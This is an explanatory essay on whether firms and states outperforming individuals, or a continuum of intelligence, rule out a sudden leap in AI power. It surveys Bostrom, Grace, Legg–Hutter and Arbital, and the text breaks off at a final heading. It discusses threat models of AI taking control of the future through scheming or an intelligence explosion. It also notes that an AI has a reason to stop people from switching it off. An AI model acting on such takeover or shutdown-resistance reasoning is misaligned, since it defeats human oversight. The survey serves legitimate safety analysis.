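# Does a continuum of intelligence from people to superintelligence rule out a sudden leap in AI power?

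## The argument from a continuum and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly as capable as a typical person at most of those tasks. Researchers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about how long it would last and who would hold power at the end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set many of the terms of the debate, took seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff that gives one actor a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all others combined.

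Some writers answer this worry by pointing to firms and states. Large organisations can design an airliner or run a national tax system, which no single person can do. If such organisations count as more intelligent than their members, then people have long lived beside superior intelligence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had worried about the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis replies in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (2025) that humanity already exerts control over nation states, whose capabilities exceed any individual's. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had drawn a similar parallel with corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).

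### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Cognitive ability comes in all degrees, with no gap between people, organisations and possible AI systems. This is the claim of a continuum of intelligence.
2. Firms and states already lie above any single person on that continuum.
3. Firms and states have not taken over from humanity.
4. AI systems will move up the same continuum.
5. Therefore AI will not suddenly overpower humanity.

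The conclusion contains the words "suddenly" and "overpower", but nothing in premise 1 corresponds to either. People who find the argument persuasive tend to fill the gap with a general feeling that things are continuous. But "continuity" can mean three things here: that every level of ability is possible (continuity of degree), that progress passes through the levels gradually (continuity of time), or that an actor's power rises in proportion to its ability (continuity of power).

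A continuum of possible ability levels does not imply that ability will rise gradually over time. In an invented example, two companies compete for building contracts, and the quality of their bids can take any value from 0 to 100. The first company's bids stay at 50. The second company uses software whose bids score 40, until one morning the supplier replaces it with a version that scores 60. The scores in between are still possible, but the second company's bids never had any of them.

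Now suppose that the software improves by one point a month instead, and that the client always hires the better bidder. At 49 the second company wins no contracts, and two months later, at 51, it wins all of them. The next thirty points of improvement will add nothing to its share of the work. The company's power leaps even though its ability is continuous in both degree and time.

Let $a$ stand for ability, $t$ for time and $P$ for power. Continuity of degree concerns which values $a$ can take, continuity of time concerns the curve $a(t)$, and continuity of power concerns the curve $P(a)$. People would experience the combination, $P(a(t))$, which can rise sharply if either curve is steep.

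Premise 1 is therefore a weaker claim than it looks, and many who expect a fast takeoff accept it. Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff, as Grace describes it in her reading notes *Superintelligence 6*, shows a continuum as a rising curve. Machine intelligence passes the human level, then a "crossover" after which the AI itself supplies most of the inputs to its further growth, then the level of human civilisation as a whole, and finally "strong superintelligence". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that ranking minds on a line does not show how fast intelligence will develop, and that a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence presupposes such a line, since otherwise there is no quantity to grow.

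The appeal to firms and states also rests on the assumption that AI will improve slowly, as human organisations have. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom guesses that all the effort to make networks and organisations more efficient raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year, and he adds that organisations run by humans work on human timescales. Premise 3 describes how people coped with organisations that improved slowly. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI improves slowly too, which the argument was supposed to establish.

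### What would count as a jump

The standard definition of a discontinuity, the opposite of gradual progress, comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity occurs when one technological advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led us to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If the best chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program scored 250 points above the trend, that would be a discontinuity of five years. AI Impacts gives a similar example from one set of computer-chess records, a discontinuity in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress at earlier rates.

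The definition always refers to a particular measure, so the same event can be a large jump on one measure and little or no jump on another. Applying it also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide how to extend the old trend. AI Impacts excludes trivial cases in which a measure goes from zero to one, as the number of scooters of a new brand does on the first day of production. Apart from those cases, it considers jumps of more than about ten years rare in the history of technology, and at the time of writing it had verified around five.

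Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. The best-known route to a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. AI Impacts observes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the one before, although it might look much like one to people watching. For example, if each year's gain were double the previous year's, no single advance would stand out, and a forecaster who had spotted the doubling would report that everything was on trend. Yet the gain in the tenth year would be 512 times the gain in the first. Showing that AI will produce no discontinuity therefore does not show that anyone will have time to react.

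AI Impacts keeps ability and power apart as well. One common argument for expecting a jump starts from human evolution: people are vastly more successful than other hominids, though little evolutionary time separates them. As AI Impacts puts it, this would suggest a discontinuity in the *returns* to intelligence, "if not in intelligence itself". (It is not persuaded even of that much as a guide to AI, partly because evolution was not selecting for the things at which humans now excel.)

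### A score on which every agent has a place

All of this takes for granted that there is something to measure. The most careful attempt to say what it is comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After reviewing some seventy informal definitions, they settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

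$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which two coins are tossed repeatedly and the player earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.

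The remaining term decides how much each environment counts. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The score $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is a weighted sum of performance over all computable tasks, with far more weight on the simple ones. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting as a form of Occam's razor. They argue that an intelligent agent should try simple explanations before complicated ones, and the weighting gives higher scores to agents that do.

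An agent that acts at random is at the bottom of this scale, leaving aside agents that try to fail. A program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations ranks higher, followed by one that remembers two steps back, then one that also plans a step ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, ranks below the table-keeping program because it can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined as the one that makes the best possible use of its experience given these weights, is at the top. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would fall. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they allow that some learning algorithms might not be far behind humans.

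The score yields a continuum because it is a single real number, so any two agents can be compared, and because every score between theirs is also possible. Given a weak agent and a strong one, we can define a third that tosses a biased coin at the start and then behaves as one or the other for the rest of its existence. Its score is the average of the two, weighted by the coin's bias, so varying the bias gives every score in between. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, uses the score as a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence (AI that outperforms large groups of experts) to AIXI. But the continuum tells us little, because the gaps in it can be filled by agents like the coin-tosser, which no laboratory has any reason to build.

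A system's score on this scale is well defined but impossible to compute. Finding $K(\mu)$ means finding the shortest program that does a certain job. That requires knowing which shorter programs eventually finish with the right output, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the score by sampling instead. They generated random programs in a language of eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so the average favours simple environments without a separate weighting.

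A worse difficulty than computation is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which in the theory means the choice of a "reference machine". Legg and Veness point out that a language built for handling lists would favour agents that are good with lists. Legg and Hutter expected that, for highly capable agents, switching between reasonably simple machines would make little difference. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can greatly change scores. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they construct weights under which the likeliest environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Judged by those weights, the foolish agent comes arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI,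 designed for one set of weights and judged by another, can come arbitrarily close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine, which nobody had done.

These adversarial weights are contrived, but ordinary weights are odd too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest almost completely determines an agent's score. Running a company or fighting a war presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so the abilities that matter most to an argument about power would barely affect the score.

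### Whether there is one scale at all

Some critics think the trouble with the Legg–Hutter weights reflects a deeper problem. The writer Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, each its own continuum, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but no evidence supports any particular order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than humans.

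Kelly also predicted that a general-purpose mind would never match specialised ones, because every design trades one strength against another. That prediction has held up poorly. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, one of the recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list. But Kelly's claim about dimensions does not depend on the prediction, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel have since stated that claim more carefully.

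Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, in which general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They agree that it comes in degrees but deny that those degrees fall on a single scale. To get one number, somebody must sort all possible tasks into types, give each type a weight and add up the results. A system that scores 3.56 on one such model will score quite differently on another that is about as plausible. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single domain. Neither a ridiculous mistake nor a brilliant test result would therefore show whether a system has great general ability. Genewein and colleagues, who favor the single scale, concede that the abilities of real systems may be "jagged" compared with the human level.

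Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that it is not, and grant that gains in intelligence may not always become gains in power. They find little comfort in this, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". They think a similar gap could open between AI and us.

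This reply seems right as far as it goes. If one agent does at least as well as another at every task, it ranks at least as high however we weight the tasks. If each agent is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on the weights, and the critics are correct that no neutral weights exist. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a case between these two, in which the weaker party keeps a few advantages that do not help it in a conflict. Squirrels, for example, are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but people decide whether to cut down the wood. So one being can outclass another without a common scale. The chimpanzee comparison shows that such a gap is possible, but it gives no reason to think that AI will reach it soon or by a jump.

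The objection weakens premise 2 more. A firm is better than a single person at some tasks and worse at others, so "firms lie above people" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks.

### Three ways to be more capable

Bostrom roughly sorts tasks by describing three kinds of superintelligence, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on that chapter. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

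How much extra workers help, compared with extra speed, depends on how a task divides. A parallelisable task, such as checking a million invoices, splits into parts that many workers can do at the same time. In a serial task each step must wait for the last, so extra workers do not speed it up. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only slightly quicker than one. A group also spends effort on communication that a single fast mind avoids. She infers that a comparable speed superintelligence could do whatever a collective one could, at least as well. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

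Quality is harder to define, and Bostrom admits that it is unclear which problems require it. In *Superintelligence* he describes them as problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that one can check separately, so a loosely connected group cannot solve them piece by piece. He suggests that they may include some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategic thinking. The inclusion of strategy should concern anyone reassured by premise 3, because it is the ability that an actor determined to gain power would most want.

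Firms and states are closest to the collective form of superintelligence, but they do not strictly qualify. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* uses Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing organisations are among those current systems, so none can meet the definition. AISafety.info describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence that have neither superhuman speed nor superhuman quality. If that is correct, the history in premise 3 concerns one kind of advantage, on tasks that many people can divide among themselves. An AI system could have the same advantage, since its owners can run many copies, and it could also think faster or better. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the other two. Comparing AI with people or firms therefore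 requires checking, for each task, whether the work can be divided, whether speed decides the outcome, and whether it needs an idea that no member of the group would have had.

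## The view that organisations already exceed individual minds

People who compare AI with organisations usually rely on two claims, that organisations outdo any single person at many of the tasks that bring power, and that they pursue aims no single person chose. This is weaker than claiming that firms meet Bostrom's strict definition of superintelligence, which the comparison seldom requires. If both claims are true, a theory of AI catastrophe should fit people's long experience with firms and states. Katja Grace set out this argument in explicit steps, so her version is the easiest to test.

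### Replacing "AI" with "corporation"

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace starts from what she takes to be the usual case for expecting catastrophe. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case runs roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are economically valuable and because training may produce them unintentionally.
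2. Their goals will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, goals that are useful for a while and then deadly seem easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a system one particular goal reliably.
3. Systems with such goals could take control of the future. They might do it quickly, through better technology, better scheming or an intelligence explosion, or slowly, by accumulating resources.

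She then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the original argument. In her version, goal-directed behaviour is valuable in corporations too. A firm whose only objective is revenue might be profitable for years before it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. (This example is almost unchanged from the original, which described an AI with the objective of maximising a company's revenue.) Nobody has a procedure for giving a corporation a specific goal either. And since a corporation is far more intelligent than a person, power should flow to corporations until they control the future.

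Grace admits that a couple of pieces of the argument do not carry over to corporations, but she does not think it depends on them. She also agrees that it points to "real issues with corporations". But she objects that the argument implies people should regard those issues as a threat to human existence, and they generally do not.

If the premises are about as plausible for firms as for AI, and the conclusion is false for firms, then the reasoning has left something out. Anyone who still believes the original argument needs to name a property that AI systems will have and firms lack, and explain why catastrophe depends on it. The comparison with firms does not identify that property, nor does it show that AI is safe. Grace suggests three candidates. Firms consist of people, who can restrain them somewhat, firms may not be smart enough, and their goals may not be coherent enough. She does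 not dispute any of these, but writes that "the original argument needs to make reference to these things".

Each candidate difference between firms and AI changes what one has to prove about AI. If firms are safe because they depend on human staff, the danger begins when AI systems can do without human cooperation, which may be much later than when they first outperform a person. If firms are safe because they are not smart enough, "smarter than a person" was never the right threshold, and one has to say how far above a firm the right one lies. If the difference is coherence, one has to show that AI systems will pursue their goals more single-mindedly than companies do. Grace doubts that commercial pressure will make them do so, observing that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

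Her definition of "superhuman" also limits the parallel, which is strongest against the claim that AI slightly above the best human would be enough for disaster. Corporate history contains no precedent for an AI as far above a large firm as the firm is above one employee.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that firms can have goals of their own, so talk of what a company wants is not just shorthand for what its managers want. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises List's account, on which an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and the capacity to act on both. List holds that suitably organised firms, courts and states literally have all three.

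A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors agree that their company should expand only if demand will rise and costs will hold steady. The first director believes both. The second expects demand to rise but not costs to hold steady, and the third expects the reverse. If they vote on each question separately, each passes by two to one, and the company expands on the basis of these recorded beliefs, though two of the three directors think expansion is a mistake. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and treats corporations and AI systems as two examples of the same phenomenon, noting that economists already model firms as rational agents that maximise profit.

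### Where human power comes from

Grace's second argument does not require firms to be agents. She thinks human power comes largely from what people have built up over generations, whereas people who warn about AI by comparing humans with other animals often credit human dominance to greater intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, whereas Bob can have drinks shipped to him from other continents, as well as furniture, electronics and information. A good deal of intelligence went into Bob's advantage, but nearly all of it came from Alice and everyone who lived between them.

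Bob also benefits from coordination. At most, Alice might coordinate through an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet. So a machine with only the mental capacities of one human should achieve about as much as Alice did. Grace estimates that human-level intelligence alone produces "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

The same reasoning applies to a machine somewhat above the human level. A person twice as clever as anyone else gets a somewhat larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, but not technology twice as good, because even twice one person's contribution is close to nothing in the total. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which occupied a hundred thousand people for several years even though John von Neumann, a legendarily clever mathematician, joined it.

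Suppose that the project took 6,000 hours from each of 100,000 equally useful workers, and that the work divided perfectly. One more worker would have shortened it by less than four minutes. A newcomer worth a thousand of the others would have saved about sixty hours. To finish the job in a four-hour afternoon, a newcomer would have had to be worth about 150 million workers. This is why Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superior weapons are confusing what a person does with what a society does, and are "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

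The arithmetic assumes that abilities add up, but for some tasks they do not. In a note, Grace gives the example of mathematical problems that come in levels of difficulty, where several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody, and so not humanity as a whole, can solve one at level 10. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would surpass all of human society at once. For a group whose members have abilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$, performance on some tasks behaves like the sum $a_1 + \dots + a_n$, and on others like the largest single value, $\max(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The society-sized comparison is right for the first kind of task but badly wrong for the second. Grace says that it depends on how much accomplishments in a field rest on its few most capable people, and on how many people are working on the problem. Real projects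 mix the two kinds of task. She thinks the Manhattan Project could plausibly have taken twice as many person-years without a few individuals, though she suspects that they were mostly the people running it.

The right comparison for AI is therefore usually a society, and Grace adds that this society has tools. An AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with image-generating software. The relevant measure of AI systems is the total amount of thinking they do. Together, they probably could take over the world if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann. A further question is how much of that thinking would serve the systems' own goals.

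Grace concedes a weak point in her argument. If shared knowledge and coordination matter more than individual brains, then an AI that is better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating has the advantages that matter most. Her best guess is that AI systems easily do better at both. That would put them in a stronger position than the simple story about individual intelligence implies, and she allows that correcting the story may make little difference to the outcome. Unlike Alice, a language model trained on much of what people have written starts with a large part of the knowledge Bob inherited.

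The remaining arguments are reasons a leap in AI power might be delayed. Some knowledge is unwritten and held in habits, customs or the layout of a factory, though Grace expects AI systems to pick up much of it if people give them the same opportunities as humans. A person's power also depends on rights, a job and other people's willingness to listen, all of which people might withhold from machines. If owners collect the income from their AI systems' work, the systems themselves do not grow rich.

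The strength of these reasons depends on what people choose to do, and some have already delegated a good deal to AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring first employees. One agent gathers market data, another searches patents for ideas, and a third prepares revenue forecasts, all without human oversight after the first instructions. Kolt presents the case as not hypothetical.

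### Markets and bureaucracies as earlier systems

The comparison is older than Grace's essay. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made it in a short post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). "The Singularity" is a common name for a future in which technology changes so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Shalizi claimed that it had already happened, in the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He argued that the period showed every expected sign: exponential and unpredictable technical growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, the fusion of people with machines, and vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control with a relentless drive to expand. He identified those systems as the market and the modern bureaucracy.

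The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices to explain how such systems can exceed any individual. A firm that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined, and the carmaker can likewise rely on the price of the batteries without understanding how they work. Each price condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold into a single number that strangers can act on. Bureaucracies similarly reduce detailed local knowledge to standard categories, and opinion polls summarise the views of a public.

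Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call these compressed descriptions "coarse-grainings". They count large language models, which summarise the statistical patterns in enormous bodies of text, as another way of producing them. On this view, AI joins the powerful systems that people have lived with for two centuries. Farrell and Shalizi allow that it may turn out to be very important, perhaps even comparable to markets and bureaucracies.

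In 2023 Farrell drew a strongly reassuring conclusion from this. In his view, machine-learning systems will overthrow people only to the extent that markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already done so. But his conclusion depends on his claim that neither markets and bureaucracies nor language models can make choices on their own behalf. Grace's argument cannot use that claim, because her parallel works only if corporations pursue goals. Shalizi avoids even the word "purpose" for markets and bureaucracies, which he calls "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls it a fundamental misconception to discuss large models as intelligent agents. This tradition and Grace's argument therefore cannot simply be counted as two sources of support for the same view.

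The denial of agency is also the part that has aged worst. It may well be true of a language model considered as a summary of text, but it is less informative about a system that uses such a model to gather data, choose a next step and carry it out, as the agents in Kolt's example do. By List's test, a system is an agent if it represents the world, has aims and acts on them. Using a statistical model of language to do this does not disqualify a machine.

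Sebastian Benthall made a more direct challenge in 2012, during an online debate about AI risk. He argued that the people most afraid of superintelligence had overlooked existing organisations, in which he included computers as well as staff. He said that organisations have preferences in the economists' sense and are very good at satisfying them. They also work at improving their own thinking, since an organisation that can raise money can buy computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research. He concluded that many organisations already met the worriers' own criteria for a superhuman intelligence engaged in self-improvement.

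Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, replied that organisations are not versatile enough. He defined a superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, including chess, theorem-proving, social manipulation and composing music. An organisation might beat the typical person at digging oil wells, but it would be unusual for one to beat the typical person at everything. He added that organisations are limited by their members, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

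Benthall answered each point, arguing that an organisation with no use for music should not be marked down for composing badly, that an organisation needing a good flute-player would hire one, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers.

The first answer is too generous. If we judge an agent only on the skills relevant to its own goals, Deep Blue, which had no goal except winning at chess, becomes one of the most intelligent things ever built. The answer about the flute-player is better. An organisation with enough money can buy almost any skill that is for sale, and for questions of power this may matter more than whether the organisation "has" the skill in Muehlhauser's sense. But it can only buy human skill this way, at the level of the best person available.

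### Past leaps as new forms of organisation

The boldest recent statement of the view is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by three researchers at Google (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). It rejects the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike ability. James Evans also co-wrote the work describing large models as social technologies, but this paper argues that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new social unit of thinking rather than from upgrades to individual brains.

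Their first case is primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that shared intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and in that sense the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". They add that if human intelligence has always been collective, it is unclear what "human scale" means as a level for AI to pass.

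Evans and others also report experimental evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. They found that the models' working resembled an argument among several people with different perspectives, who questioned and checked one another, and that the models did not improve simply by thinking for longer. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models' accuracy on hard problems changed in a way that implied the pattern contributed to their success. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the pattern becomes more common when training rewards only correct answers.

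Evans and colleagues therefore conclude that the next intelligence explosion will be a society of people and machines "growing like a city", and that keeping it safe means building institutions for it. They want roles and rules that constrain AI agents whatever each agent is like, just as a courtroom works because the roles of judge and jury stay fixed whoever fills them.

The historical pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden leap than it may seem. Evans and colleagues foresee hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents, with most of the participating minds non-biological, and they do not predict that the change will be slow. Their agents can copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and recombine the results. Language and writing took human lifetimes and schooling to spread, but a new kind of organisation whose members copy themselves on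 demand would not face that delay. Genewein and colleagues list this sort of coordination as one possible path from human-level AI to superintelligence, by analogy with the way human minds combine into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", and give fully automated corporations as an example.

The experiment with reasoning models, which Evans and colleagues take to show that intelligence is social, equally shows that a single machine can do some of what a society does. If debate among several perspectives improves thinking, and one model can conduct that debate internally, then that model can have some of the benefits of a group on its own. This makes the contrast between one mind and many less useful for predicting who will hold power.

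### The reassured and the alarmed

People who agree that organisations already exceed individual minds can still draw opposite conclusions, either that people manage firms fairly well or that firms are already out of control.

Benthall (2012) was alarmed by powerful organisations with unfriendly motives, which he thought were a more pressing problem than hypothetical machines. The best-known essay in this vein is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). It begins with Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that redesigns itself to pick more and more, and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang wondered why such a clever machine could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He calls this capacity "insight", and concluded that corporations are machines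 without it. In his view, the people who run them presumably have insight, but under capitalism they are not rewarded for using it and learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

He gave the example of Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He also pointed to Google, Facebook and Amazon, which had gained enormous market power while escaping antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers. He found it ironic that technologists hoped to make future AI "friendly" when society had done nothing to align Facebook's goals with the public good.

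Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligence is a projection, in which billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because they have behaved that way themselves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that a resemblance between two things is no evidence against either. He compares the argument to saying that, because fusion power plants resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power plants and nobody will ever build the other kind.

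Alexander is right about the logic, and Chiang's description of corporations, if accurate, should make people more worried about AI. It would mean that society has failed to align entities that move at human speed, consist of human beings and leave a paper trail. Somebody in the 2012 debate suggested practising on organisations because anyone who cannot make a slow, comprehensible system behave well has little hope with a fast, obscure one. Muehlhauser thought that research on safe AI could make progress without first reforming a company. He was probably right, but the record of companies is still not encouraging.

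The reassuring version of this view assumes that firms are at least roughly under control. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists it among the counterarguments to the fear that people will lose control to more competent machines. On this argument, just as people avoid being overpowered by companies, they could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for their custom. How well the evidence supports the assumption about firms depends on how strict a standard of control one applies. No company has taken over the world, but Kolt, who also describes corporations and governments as entities with superhuman capabilities, calls the law's record in dealing with them "mixed". Grace, whose argument supporters of the reassuring version rely on most, still concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she sees no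 good reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, takes a similar middle position in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He treats all three as inventions for processing information beyond the capacity of a human mind. People once found markets and bureaucracies artificial and alienating too, but those worries faded. He suggests supervising intelligent machines like junior officials, with probation, audits and gradual promotion to wider responsibilities, because a single test before use cannot anticipate every situation. But the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and Danzig warns that machine intelligence will spread and operate so fast that there will be much less time to develop equivalent controls.

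## The view that a firm is not a superhuman mind

Critics of the comparison agree that a large firm outperforms its employees at many things, but they argue that it lacks the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes this argument most fully. Arbital was an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it.

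The article opens with a warning against the continuum fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as alike because a series of small steps connects them. Water can have any temperature between 38 and 90 degrees Celsius, and no single degree separates a pleasant bath from a lethal one, but taking many baths at 38 degrees teaches a person nothing about surviving one at 90. Similarly, firms and superintelligences may both rank above a single person on some scale, but experience with firms may be a poor guide to superintelligences.

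The objection that a firm is not a superhuman mind is fair when applied to the slogan that corporations are already superintelligences, or to anyone who relies on the continuum alone to rule out a sudden leap. It does not settle Grace's question about which difference between firms and AI matters.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* therefore lists threshold abilities, which create a new safety problem when a machine acquires them. For example, a program has a reason to stop people switching it off once it knows that it has an off switch and chooses its actions by their expected consequences. Firms pass several of these thresholds because their staff can learn new subjects, understand the wider world, and model people well enough to deceive them. The harder thresholds concern how far a group can exceed the abilities of its members.

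### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Boeing's best airliner is surely far better than the best one that any single Boeing engineer could design. Arbital accepts this as strongly superhuman performance and attributes it to the fact that many people can work on the design in parallel. The contrasting example is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably play little better than that player would alone, and so would lose to the world champion, much as an online team called "the World" lost a chess game to Garry Kasparov.

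The date matters because in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, so a company did become superhuman at Go by building a machine that was. Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining superintelligence, since people could in theory pass any test by inventing a superintelligence and having it take the test. To rule this out, they restrict the human side to the technology and knowledge of 2010. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would have to beat a group roughly the size of a large corporation.

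Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes superhumanly *broad* ability from superhumanly *high* ability. A rocket company might employ one person who excels at engines, another at aerodynamics and another at electronics. Together they are good at more things than any one person could be, but in each field the company is only as good as its specialist. Miles thinks advanced AI could have both kinds of ability.

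This distinction depends on how we count tasks. If designing a rocket is one task, the company is far better at it than any engineer, but if it is several hundred tasks, the company just has a wider range of skills. Miles's point is therefore most convincing for work that is hard to divide. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

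A group can do better than its typical member by asking everybody for an idea and keeping the best one, though with diminishing returns. But somebody in charge has to recognise the best idea. During AlphaGo's match against Lee, a commentator thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would almost certainly have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it.

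Greater intelligence also helps more at some tasks than at others, depending on how far performance can rise above the best human level, or the "headroom". In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace points out that nobody can improve on a competent adult at tic-tac-toe and forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that will matter, but does not think this is obvious.

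### Surprise, forecasts and strategy

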